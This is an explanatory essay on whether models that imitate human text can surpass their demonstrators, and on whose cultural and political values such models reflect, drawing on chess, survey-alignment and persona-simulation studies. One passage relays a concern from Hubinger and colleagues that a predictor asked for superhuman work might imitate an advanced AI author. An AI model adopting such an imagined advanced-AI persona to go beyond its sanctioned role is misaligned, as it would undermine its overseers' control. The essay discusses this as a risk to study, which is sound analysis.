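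Another possible explanation is that 1500 is about as well as a network of this size can play without being shown the board. All three networks had these limits, and the two successful models both stopped at about 1500. If this explanation is right, we can learn little about the third model's teachers from its failure. Training a larger network on the same three sets could settle this.

Later chess work suggests that the skill of the players being imitated does limit larger networks. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a network of 210 million parameters on 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800. The network, which always plays its most probable legal move, reached a rating of 1837, then 1890 after further training on games between players rated at least 2200. Those ratings come from matches against a weakened Stockfish and aren't comparable with Lichess ratings, so they can't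 show whether the network plays better than the people it imitates. But Badanin also mentions a network of 270 million parameters that learned from Stockfish's evaluations instead of human moves and reached 2895 on Lichess, and he says his own model is far weaker. A network of roughly this size can evidently play much better than one that only imitates people.

An imitator can also fall well below its demonstrators. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a chess system that combines small models of individual grandmasters. It reports that ten such models scored between 57.8 and 65.6 against Stockfish at level 0, apparently as a percentage of the available points. A grandmaster would beat that setting nearly every time. The weakest of the ten had the smallest training sets, so part of the problem was probably too few games. A system that is "at most human-level" can therefore be much worse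 than human-level, and someone who relies on an imitator of experts may get mediocre work.

### Why a low temperature works like a vote

The theorem about averages, which Zhang and colleagues call Proposition 1, explains why their models didn't surpass their teachers at a temperature of 1. A score is just a sum of rewards multiplied by probabilities, so a model that averages the experts' probabilities also averages their scores. For k experts who answer the same questions equally often, with average scores R₁ to Rₖ, this gives

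R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the largest Rᵢ

More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes perfect learning.

Changing the temperature changes the probabilities after the model has learned them. If an option has probability p, then at temperature T its new probability is

p^(1/T) ÷ the sum of p^(1/T) over all options

At T = 1 nothing changes. As T approaches zero, the option that started out most probable takes everything, however small its lead.

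Two weak chess players in the same position might each find the good move 40 percent of the time and otherwise blunder, the first losing her queen and the second his rook. A model that imitates both equally gives the good move a probability of 40 percent and each blunder 30 percent. At a sampling temperature of 1, it plays the good move as often as the players do. Lower temperatures favor the most likely move, which here is the good one because both players sometimes choose it. The model plays it 47 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 90 percent at 0.1, and almost always near zero. Neither player could do this by always playing their own most frequent move, because that move is a blunder.

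For this to work, the right answer needs only more support than any single wrong answer, not a majority. Abreu and colleagues tested this with an encyclopedia of fictional people and places. Each simulated expert knew only 20 percent of the facts and was wrong about the rest, with mistakes that varied randomly between experts. Out of 100 experts, about 20 would agree on the truth about any given fact, while the other 80 would be split among many different errors. A model trained on paragraphs by all 100 answered over 80 percent of questions correctly near zero temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

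A low temperature makes a group of weak players more reliable, but the votes only choose among things the players already do. Zhang and colleagues say their result gives no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert, and they warn against using it as evidence of a threat from superintelligent AI.

### When the most active writers win the vote

Zhang and colleagues weight their experts equally. The web gives people weight in proportion to how much they write.

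Under plain sampling, if some experts write more than others but each expert's weight stays the same across questions, the imitator's score is an average of the experts' scores, weighted toward those who write more. It therefore can't exceed the best expert's score.

At a low temperature, unequal weights can reverse the answer. Suppose that 70 percent of people favor answer Y and 30 percent favor answer X, but that only 40 percent of the text favors Y. This doesn't take an extreme difference in activity. The people who favor X need to write 3.5 times as much per head, since

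0.7 × 1 ÷ (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3.5) = 0.4

A good imitator gives Y 40 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 31 percent at 0.5, and less than 2 percent at 0.1. Near zero it gives X almost every time, although most people favor Y. This is an inference from the theory, not the result of an experiment on a language model. It assumes only that the model has learned the text shares and that the question itself doesn't favor either group of authors.

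More generally, if a fraction s of people favor Y, the answer flips when the others write, on average, more than s/(1 − s) times as much as those who favor Y. That threshold is about 2.3 when 70 percent favor Y and 9 when 90 percent do. Differences this large are common among users of online platforms, although the people who write most may not be the ones who disagree.

In real text, temperature acts on one word or piece of a word at a time, so an answer that everybody phrases the same way has an advantage over one with many phrasings. A popular answer could lose to a less popular one because its supporters begin their sentences in different ways.

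Asking the model repeatedly and taking the most common answer doesn't help. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of samples grows, this method almost always returns the more probable of two answers, even when it is wrong. In the example, a majority vote gives Y about 25 percent of the time with 11 samples and about 2 percent with 101.

Training a model to agree with its own majority can have the same effect. *SIMIT* (2026) analyzes methods that reward a model for this agreement on a single question. If the model initially gives a particular wrong answer at least 75 percent of the time and makes 32 attempts per round, it has at least a 98 percent chance of still preferring that answer after ten rounds. Training on many questions at once can avoid this, because what the model learns from one question may help with another. These methods go beyond pure imitation, but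 they still rely on the same votes.

Whether the flip does harm depends on who is right. If Y is the belief that antibiotics kill viruses, and doctors and pharmacists write most of the text contradicting it, the model will do better than the public. If X is a fad among people who post very often, the model will do worse. We can't tell which has happened from the size of the skew.

### Programming, Gujarati and pottery

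Abreu and colleagues give a condition that helps to tell the good cases from the bad. Take two experts, a and b. Let r be an expert's expected score on a question and g the expert's share of the text about it. For the model to beat both of them overall under plain sampling, the average over questions of

(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)

must be positive. In words, whoever is better at a question should tend to be the one who writes more about it.

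In the earlier example of the lawyer and the cryptographer, suppose half of all questions are about law and half are about ciphers. The lawyer gets 90 percent of the legal questions right and 10 percent of the others, and the cryptographer does the reverse, so each scores 50 percent overall. If each writes 80 percent of the text in their own field, the model scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74 percent. If each writes half the text in each field, it scores 50 percent. If each writes only 20 percent of the text in their own field, it scores 26 percent, far worse than either of them.

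Abreu and colleagues found the same pattern in their invented encyclopedia. Even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, a model trained on enough experts became nearly perfect, provided the experts mostly wrote about what they knew. *Mixture of Masters* offers some support from chess. Its combined system played better than versions of the same size whose parts had learned from randomly shuffled games, so keeping each grandmaster's games together mattered more than having several parts.

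Applying this to real skills requires a baseline. A natural one is an imaginary corpus in which everyone alive wrote the same amount. The skew raises the ceiling for a skill if the real corpus contains more and better demonstrations of it than the imaginary one would, and lowers the ceiling if the demonstrations are fewer or worse.

**Programming.** Most people can't program, but whoever wrote a randomly chosen line of code usually can, at least a little, because hardly anyone else writes code. Programs are text, so the web contains programs as well as descriptions of programming. People also tend to answer the questions they understand, which is what Abreu and colleagues' condition requires. In the earlier question-and-answer example, the 24 percent of members who knew the subject well wrote 52 percent of the answers. If those members agree and everyone else's mistakes differ, sampling at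 a low temperature raises their answer's share from 52 percent to almost 100.

The benefit disappears if the other 48 percent all repeat the same outdated advice and the experts disagree among themselves. Context also matters, because a model that continues a file full of careless code should predict more careless code. Companies keep much of their best code private, so the best author in the corpus may not be the best programmer in the world. Still, skew clearly raises the ceiling on skill here, probably by a lot.

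Nearly all native Gujarati speakers speak it better than everyday life requires. A corpus that represented everyone equally would contain roughly 60 times as much Gujarati as Common Crawl does. Some of the Gujarati on the web comes from translation programs, so it may also be a poor example of how people use the language. This skew lowers the ceiling for using Gujarati well, such as catching a joke or choosing the right form of address for an aunt.

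Knowledge is different, because a model can learn chemistry from English text and might then explain it in Gujarati even if no chemist ever has. Abreu and colleagues call combining different people's knowledge "skill generalization", and found it harder than voting or selection. They asked questions that needed one fact from each of two experts. If the question was where a book's author was born, for example, one expert knew who wrote the book and the other knew that writer's birthplace. The model answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised its score to over 60 percent.

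Tests of real models also suggest that knowledge carries over only partly between languages. MMLU-ProX, a benchmark from early 2025, contains the same exam questions in many languages. In its first results, the best models answered over 70 percent correctly in English but only around 40 percent in Swahili, which tens of millions of people speak but comparatively few write online. Newer models have very likely narrowed that gap, and most models in such tests are no longer pure imitators. A translated exam also can't show whether a model can handle topics that people discuss mainly in Swahili.

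Published definitions of human-level skill can hide this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues include knowledge of English usage in their tests, so a well-educated adult who speaks only Gujarati would lose marks. A system could fully meet their definition and still speak Gujarati worse than a ten-year-old in Ahmedabad.

**Pottery.** A random person can't throw a pot on a wheel. A random sentence about pottery perhaps comes from a hobbyist or a shop, and the most skilled person writing about it is a potter who also likes to write. The best potter may have written nothing. Her sense of how wet the clay should feel, like the care worker's grip, hardly ever gets into text. If everyone wrote the same amount, potters would write as much as anyone else, so the skew in who writes does lower the highest level of skill found in text, but it accounts for only a small part of what is lost.

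Some of a potter's knowledge is well documented, including glaze recipes, firing temperatures and the chemistry of clay. A model could easily know more about these than most working potters, yet still give poor advice on technique. The definitions used by the Forecasting Research Institute and by Hendrycks and colleagues don't capture this gap because both leave out physical skill. A system could therefore count as "human-level" under either definition without being able to handle objects.

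### Is predicting people harder than being one?

The ceiling described so far depends on the demonstrators. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI for more than two decades, argues that no such ceiling exists, because predicting what people write is harder than writing it.

A web page might list numbers followed by their prime factors, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The author probably chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. This is easy with small numbers, but nobody knows a fast way to do it when the primes have hundreds of digits, even though a computer can multiply such primes in an instant. A scientific paper poses a similar problem. Its authors copied their results from an experiment, but a model would have to predict how the experiment turned out to get the results section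 exactly right.

Predicting mistakes is another example. Someone who could predict exactly which errors a student will make on an exam would have to understand both the subject and the student much better than the student does. She could imitate the student convincingly, wrong answers included, without being prone to those errors herself. Yudkowsky concludes that the difficulty of the training task isn't capped at the smartest author's level.

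Proposition 1 doesn't refute this, because it assumes that each expert answers the same question the model is given. The person who wrote the list of primes had the answers before writing the question. So a perfect predictor would seem to factor numbers better than any person could, even under plain sampling. But a predictor with superhuman understanding would still write the student's wrong answers when continuing the exam. Since the proposition already assumes perfect prediction, it holds for such text however intelligent the predictor is.

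The main objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that we can infer little about what a real model learns from the difficulty of perfect prediction. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where you see your opponent's move in advance, but in a strong code, perfect play would require breaking the code. A player who wins a third of the time has learned nothing about codes, and it would be odd to call her a good codebreaker just because the game is hard.

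Real models also have limited computing power, and they should use it where it improves their predictions most. Reproducing the reasoning that leads people to a systematic mistake often takes less computation than other ways of predicting it. Random slips are hardly worth predicting. Chess gives some idea of how far current models are from perfect prediction. Badanin reports that Maia-3, the best system for predicting human moves, gets 57.1 percent of them right.

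It is more useful to ask where a model's current skill comes from. One could test this by having a model predict directly how a news story will end, then having it continue the notes of a person who is reasoning about the story step by step. If the notes lead to better answers, much of the model's skill comes from copying the steps that people take. If the direct answer is better, the model has learned something that the people it imitates don't know. Abreu and colleagues' result with intermediate steps supports the copying explanation, though it is only one experiment with invented facts. The source of the skill probably differs by task, since a model has been trained on far more news than any person has read and may predict how such stories end well without intermediate steps.

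The order of a text can also help a model exceed its demonstrators. If records of chess games named the winner before the moves, a user could start a record with "White wins" and let the model continue as White. That would select for good play by White, although Black blundered in many of the games that White won. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier system, Decision Transformer, that learned from examples labeled with how well they had turned out. It could sometimes achieve a better outcome than any in its training data when asked for one.

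Hubinger and colleagues also treat language models as predictors, but they expect the useful output to stay around the level of whoever the model predicts. If they are right, the ceiling on a task is the most capable author that a context can plausibly select, perhaps with extra time or a team of colleagues. Skew in authorship then matters a great deal, because selecting a rare kind of expert requires a very specific context. If Yudkowsky is right, a good enough predictor would surpass the best human. Skew would then determine which subjects it masters first, and a corpus full of specialists' work would help it reach that level sooner.

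The two views are compatible to some extent, since a model's understanding could grow well past the human level while its writing still resembles the work of people. But Hubinger and colleagues see a danger in trying to get better-than-human work from such a model. If a user asks for a proof far beyond the ability of any living mathematician, a good predictor should infer that a person probably didn't write it. The most plausible author would be an advanced AI, so the model would imitate one.

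## What "human-level" means for conduct

People ask models whether to lend money to a cousin or how to word a complaint more often than they ask for a proof beyond any living mathematician, and they seldom say whose judgment they want. A model's default behavior is what it does when nothing in the context indicates whom to imitate. If a model is trained only to imitate web text, its default should reflect how much of that text each group wrote, so it should resemble the people who write most of the web. Developers train assistants further, which changes the default.

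In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) calls it the "average human fallacy" to assume that a language model represents the average person. Lin argues that developers train models on vast but biased text and then tune them for accuracy and helpfulness. A model could still resemble some people more than others, and several research groups have tried to measure which ones.

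### Comparing models with survey respondents

Most of the measurements use the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples of adults in dozens of countries the same questions about family, religion, politics and trust. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) put the questions from the survey's 2017–2022 round to OpenAI's GPT, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. On 262 measures combined, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away.

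Psychologists call populations like the Canadian and German ones WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. To test whether the model was WEIRD too, Atari and colleagues scored its similarity to each country by correlating its answers with the country's average answers. They then compared these scores with an existing measure of each country's cultural distance from the United States, available for 49 countries. The correlation was −0.70, so similarity tended to fall as cultural distance increased. Distance accounts for about half of the variation in the similarity scores (0.70² = 0.49).

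Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause, because people in less WEIRD places are less likely to read, use the internet, or write text that AI companies can easily collect. They didn't test this directly. The similarity scores rose with national income per person (a correlation of 0.85), the United Nations' index of human development (0.85) and the share of people online (0.69). If web access were the whole explanation, we might expect its correlation to be the highest. But the rich countries and the connected countries are mostly the same, so we can't tell from these correlations how much web access explains.

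The resemblance went beyond opinions. In one task, people choose which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, belong together. WEIRD people tend to pair hair with beard, which belong to the same category, while others more often pair hair with shampoo because people use them together. GPT's answers were closest to those of the Dutch, Finns, Swedes and Irish, out of 31 populations. The researchers also asked it how an average person might complete the sentence "I am...", and it mostly listed personal traits, whereas people in less WEIRD societies more often mention family and social roles. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models told to answer as a "typical person" fall among the Catholic countries of Europe on a standard map of world values.

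However, no country's answers closely matched GPT's, and GPT was an outlier on two of the main statistical dimensions Atari and colleagues found in the answers. So GPT's default answers aren't those of a typical American either, even if Americans' answers are the closest to them.

Also in 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at Stanford compared models with groups within the United States. They took about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, recorded the probability each model gave each answer, and compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. The models differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that models tuned with human feedback leaned left and poorly reflected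 the views of people aged 65 and over.

The models tested in these two studies are long out of date. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) compared five somewhat later models. For each model, it ranked countries by how closely the model's answers matched those of their people, then checked how well this ranking agreed with rankings by Westernness, schooling, industry, wealth and political rights. A score of 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. GPT-3.5 scored 0.28 for Westernness and 0.42 for political rights, while BLOOM, whose training text covers 46 languages, scored 0.11 and 0.30. We would expect this difference if it matters who wrote the training text. But all five models scored about the same for wealth, between 0.15 and 0.18.

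*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested models of 2026 with personal dilemmas instead of survey questions. The researchers collected 840 responses from versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, covering ten countries and seven languages, and scored how far each favored the individual over the group. They compared these scores with survey answers from the same countries. All three models favored the individual more than the survey respondents did, by an average of 0.76 on the study's scale, and the gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85). The bias was stronger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles and reversed in dilemmas about authority at work.

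Japan was the only country for which the models were too collectivist, by 0.43. The researchers attribute this to traditional stereotypes, which would make sense if the models had learned about Japan partly from foreigners' descriptions of it.

All such results depend somewhat on method. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes tests in which changing a question's wording significantly altered the models' answers. It also mentions a study of ten models and 20 countries that placed the models in a moderate cultural middle ground, though the United States was the best match. The general direction seems well supported, but the exact distances are less reliable.

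### From opinions to behavior

Advice is closer to conduct than survey answers are, but it still isn't conduct. Contreras compared models' self-descriptions with their writing and found almost no correlation, which is a good reason not to treat a model's stated values as an accurate description of what it would do.

Economic games measure behavior more directly. In a dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give a stranger, and can keep it all. In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei, Matthew Jackson and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT play this and several other classic games, and compared their choices with those of tens of thousands of people from over 50 countries. When the chatbots' choices differed from typical human choices, they were mostly more generous and cooperative. The researchers estimated that the chatbots acted roughly as if they gave equal weight to their own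 payoff and their partner's.

An average person would therefore be a stingier partner than ChatGPT. But the chatbots had no real money at stake, and OpenAI had trained both to be helpful. Their generosity could come from that training, from the many approving things people have written about sharing, or from both.

### How post-training changes the default

Researchers compare the same model before and after post-training to separate the influence of web authors from that of developers. Post-training is everything that developers do to a model after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised tuning, in which the model imitates written examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning and training on which answers people prefer come later.

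In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions expressed by language models with those of different groups of Americans. Models that had only been pretrained were closest to Americans who had low incomes, held moderate views and were Protestant or Catholic. After tuning with human feedback, OpenAI's models moved toward liberal, educated and well-off Americans, who seem more like the contractors who rated the answers. The political researcher David Rozado reported a similar pattern in 2024, with chat models leaning left on political tests and pretrained models scoring near the center.

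The results for pretrained models warrant some caution because Rozado found that these models often gave incoherent answers. A model that answers nearly at random will look moderate, and its answers will be closest to those of whichever group is most evenly divided, whether or not that group wrote much of the training text.

Ziaei tested one model family at each stage of training, measuring the variety of the opinions it predicted rather than their average. The models were given descriptions, each about 60 words long, of real survey respondents from 12 countries and predicted how those people had answered six questions. For each country and question, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the real answers, and 0 means they were all the same.

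| Stage | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained only | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference tuning | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The gap between the two sets of countries opened with supervised tuning, and later stages didn't close it. The table shows that this developer's tuning removed variety unevenly. It isn't strong evidence that developers, rather than web authors, reduced Nigerians and Bangladeshis to stereotypes, because the pretrained model may not have understood Nigerians as well as it understood Americans. That model was right 50.3 percent of the time, while always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6 percent. Some of its variety was probably noise, which would also produce equal ratios for every country. In another family, Qwen, the gap was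 never larger than 0.08, so a large gap isn't inevitable.

Reward training can easily outweigh the text shares. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for its ideal result:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is larger when the developer allows the model to move further from its pretrained behavior. Suppose a pretrained model gives two answers equally often and raters prefer one by 0.1 points. After training at β = 10, the model gives the preferred answer 73 percent of the time, and at β = 50, over 99 percent.

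Raters can overrule authors in the same way. If a view starts at 20 percent probability and β times its reward advantage is 3, its weight becomes 0.2 × e³ ≈ 4.0 against 0.8 for the alternative, so its probability rises to 83 percent. Reward can raise the probability of any view except one that has zero probability in the pretrained model.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this kind of amplification with data they controlled. They chose survey questions on which the majorities of two American groups disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans, and built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They then tuned three pretrained models on these sets by several methods. On questions covered in training, every method made the models more lopsided than the data. For instance,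 a model trained on 70 percent Democratic answers would side with Democrats more than 70 percent of the time. The models also leaned the same way on questions outside the training, though less strongly.

The method affected the amplification more than the model or group did, and letting the models reason before answering mostly removed the amplification. A second round of supervised tuning on balanced data brought a biased model back to the middle, but direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, left it almost as biased as before.

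Developers push models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared pretrained and tuned versions of four model families on conflicts between a culture's norms and a person's own preferences. Tuning made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more likely to favor the person's preference, but it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow the norm.

Post-training seems to contribute more than web authors do to assistants' political lean and the sameness of their answers. Web authors are still a plausible cause of the models' resemblance to people in rich Western countries. BLOOM's results suggest this, but the models that Zhou and colleagues compared differ in much more than who wrote their training text. A better test would be to give the same model Atari and colleagues' questions before and after post-training.

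### Better and worse than the average person

People who worry about skewed training text usually assume, with some reason, that it makes a model's conduct worse. The most active posters on some sites are unusually hostile, and people seldom write about everyday restraint. People who publish may also be vainer and more opinionated than people who don't, since they have to believe that strangers would like to hear from them, so modest people may always have left less text behind.

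There is little research on writers' personalities, and it doesn't fully support this. In 2008, Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues found that American students who scored high on openness to new experiences and neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and low moods, were more likely to keep a blog. In the same year, Yair Amichai-Hamburger and colleagues compared about 70 Israeli Wikipedia contributors with a similar number of other people. The contributors scored lower on agreeableness. They also scored lower on openness, the opposite of the bloggers. Different kinds of writing evidently attract different people. Neither study weighted people by how much they wrote, and a disagreeable person can still write a fair and useful article.

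The skew between countries may push conduct the other way. Joseph Henrich, who co-wrote *Which Humans?*, had earlier worked with anthropologists and economists who ran games for real money in 15 small-scale societies. In one of them, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

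People in societies that traded more in markets tended to make larger offers. In a second set of games, published in 2010, people who bought more of their food rather than growing or hunting it gave more to anonymous partners, as did followers of a world religion such as Islam or Christianity. Henrich and colleagues suggest that markets and large religions help to spread norms of fairness toward people outside one's own circle. The partners in these games came from the players' own communities, so the games did not test fairness toward foreigners.

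Atari and colleagues describe WEIRD populations as more trusting of strangers, less loyal to their local groups and less respectful of authority. A model trained largely on their writing could therefore treat strangers more fairly than the average person does. This bias is useful in an assistant because the people it works with are strangers.

An invented example shows how the two skews could combine. Suppose that people in heavily commercial societies give a stranger 45 dollars out of 100 on average, everyone else gives 30, and half of humanity belongs to each group. The average person gives 37.50. If the commercial half writes 90 percent of the text, the average weighted by text is 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 30 = 43.50. Now suppose that people who write a lot are less generous than their neighbors. If they give 4 dollars less, the weighted average falls to 39.50, which is still above the human average.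 If they give 8 dollars less, it falls to 35.50, which is below it. The direction of the overall skew therefore depends on the sizes of the two skews, which nobody has measured for web text.

Zhou and colleagues tested more directly whether less WEIRD models behave worse. They asked three language models to judge whether each survey answer from the five models violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two judges said it was one. On a sample of 150 answers, the judges agreed with the researchers' final decisions 91 percent of the time.

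| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ranking by Westernness | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Answers violating the Universal Declaration (%) | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Answers violating the Southeast Asian declaration (%) | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 14.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to violate human rights. That range matches their gaps with GPT-4, which are 2.1 points for Qwen and 3.7 for BLOOM. But GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of the five models, did no better than Qwen. The pattern reverses under the Southeast Asian declaration, which the three more Western models violated in 15.3 percent of answers on average, compared with 14.0 percent for the other two.

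Some of the violations are also odd. The judges flagged GPT-4 and BLOOM for saying that a country's elections "fairly often" exclude opposition candidates, a factual claim that may well be true. GPT-4 was also both a judge and one of the models being judged. OpenAI had tuned GPT-4 extensively to avoid offensive answers, whereas the original BLOOM had only been pretrained. With five models that differ in so many ways, the study can't show that more diverse authors cause worse conduct.

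Individual questions show why someone might prefer the skewed default. Asked whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never justified", as did 91 percent of New Zealanders but only 23 percent of people in Tajikistan. A model that reproduced humanity's average view would be more tolerant of domestic violence, which few people would consider better.

The same default can be worse on other questions. A Nigerian woman might ask whether to postpone buying a car so that she can pay her cousin's school fees. If the model tells her to put her own goals first, because the people who wrote its training text would tell each other that, the advice could seem selfish to everyone involved, including her. Whether skew improves a model's conduct depends on the kind of conduct, and it may well improve how a model handles fairness to strangers while worsening how it handles loyalty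 to relatives.

### Asking a model to be someone else

An unrepresentative default would matter less if a prompt could replace it, and there is a good argument that it could. The mixture of authors determines how often each way of thinking appears in a model's training data, but not necessarily which ones the model can learn. To predict what an angry landlord and a patient nurse would write, a model has to represent both anger and patience, and it may learn both well even if landlords write ten times as much as nurses. A developer or user could then prompt for patience alone. On this view, the author shares are evidence of how a model behaves by default, but fairly weak evidence of what it has learned to represent.

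Lisa Argyle and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3, a model from before assistants became the norm. They wrote short first-person descriptions of real respondents to American election surveys, with details such as age, race, income and party, and had the model fill in each person's vote. The simulated votes in three presidential elections had correlations of 0.9 or more with the real ones. Argyle and colleagues proposed using such "silicon samples" to test surveys cheaply before giving them to people.

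By the updating rule for authors, such a description shifts the weight toward people likely to have written it. Argyle and colleagues picked a favorable case, because American voters with strong party loyalties write a great deal online and a party label predicts most votes.

A prompt that begins "I am a farmer in rural Ethiopia" is a harder case. Suppose Ethiopian farmers wrote 5 percent of the English passages that start this way, and novelists, charities and students wrote the rest. The model should then give 95 percent of the weight to people imagining or describing a farmer. A longer description makes the character more specific but doesn't necessarily make the author more likely to be a farmer.

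### How well the simulations work

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three pretrained models with their post-trained versions on 59 survey questions about the economy. In one task, the models answered many times as an individual American, either with no further description or as a member of one of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants. In the other, they estimated the percentage of a group that would choose each answer.

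The pretrained models were better at playing individuals. On average, about 26 percent of their answers would have to change to match the real percentages, compared with about 42 percent for the post-trained models. That is only slightly better than picking answers at random, which would require changing 27 percent. The pretrained models did better on a measure that gives credit for near misses, beating random answers in 20 of 21 comparisons.

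The base models preserved the rough pattern of differences between groups, but shrank the differences to about 70 percent of their real size. The post-trained models roughly doubled them. A post-trained model told to be a very conservative American seems to play a caricature of one. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that this may be because an assistant is already a character, and is playing a second one on top of the first.

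The post-trained models were generally better at estimating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, which took only this test, was off by just 14 percent. So a model can estimate a group's opinions well and still be bad at imitating its members.

Larger tests have found similar results. On SimBench, a 2025 benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers and decisions, the best model scored 40.8, where 100 would be a perfect match. Instruction tuning improved the match on questions where most people agree but worsened it where they don't. The models had particular trouble simulating specific demographic groups.

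Imitating a particular person is even harder. In a 2025 "mega-study", Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave models long records of individual Americans' earlier survey answers and had them act as those people's digital twins. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2. The twins also varied less than the people did. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. People with more education and higher incomes probably also write more online, so we would expect this pattern if a prompt can't fully make up for missing authors, though educated people may also just answer surveys more consistently.

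Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, did much better. They tuned a version of Llama on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It then predicted new participants' choices better than almost all the specialized psychological models they compared it with. But they gave the model records of behavior that it couldn't have gotten from web text, so Centaur's success doesn't show that a prompt would have been enough. The participants were also mostly WEIRD.

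### Simulating whole countries

The same problems appear when researchers ask a model to answer as someone from a given country. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), in its later published form, reports that this instruction improved the match for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories with GPT-4 and its successors. For the other 19 to 29 percent, the match stayed the same or got worse.

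Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tried several ways of asking four recent models 101 survey questions. They did this for 13 combinations of language and country, and measured how far the answers were from those of the people there. The table shows how much each way of asking reduced that distance compared with asking in English without mentioning a country.

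| | Asking in the local language | "Answer as a person from..." | "Predict how a person from... would answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | 6% | 11% |

Changing only the language of the questions made the match worse for three of the four models. Asking in Arabic apparently does little to elicit the views of Arabic speakers. Asking the models to predict answers worked at least as well as asking them to role-play, which agrees with Grief-Albert and colleagues' results.

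Even the largest reduction in distance was about a fifth, though the true improvement may be larger because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer from the model with the answers of a whole population, so the distance could rarely reach zero. If 60 percent of a country says yes and 40 percent says no, the best possible single answer is still 0.4 away. Prompting helped most in places such as Jordan, Egypt, India, China and Kenya, partly because the models' default answers had been so far from those of people there. Prompts therefore recover something about people who write less English, especially their views on religion and gender roles. They helped less on trust in institutions and on democracy.

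The models may also be describing those countries at no particular date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on the values of 40 countries across several rounds of the World Values Survey. The models placed the countries more accurately than they reproduced their changes over time. A corpus that mixes pages from 2005 and 2025 could easily produce this difference.

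### When everyone in a group gives the same answer

A model can predict a group's answers accurately and still greatly understate how much its members differ. Ziaei trained a post-trained model further on 100,000 survey answers, which made it the most accurate in the study. It was right about 61 percent of the time for Nigerians and 53 percent for Americans, so by that measure it better simulated the group that writes less web text. But its answers for Americans had 73 percent of the real spread, while its answers for Nigerians had only 11 percent, because it gave the most common Nigerian answer to each question for nearly every Nigerian.

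The question about wife-beating shows this most clearly. The model predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries, but the actual average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. Someone using the simulation to plan a campaign against domestic violence in Kenya would conclude that the campaign was unnecessary.

Some loss of variety is unavoidable for a model that makes one best guess per person. If 60 of 100 people with the same description answer 2 and the other 40 answer 8, guessing 2 for all of them will be right most often. Ziaei calculated that an ideal guesser who knew only the descriptions would keep about 31 percent of the spread in answers on average. The model's guesses for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya kept less than that, so the model did not use differences that were in the descriptions.

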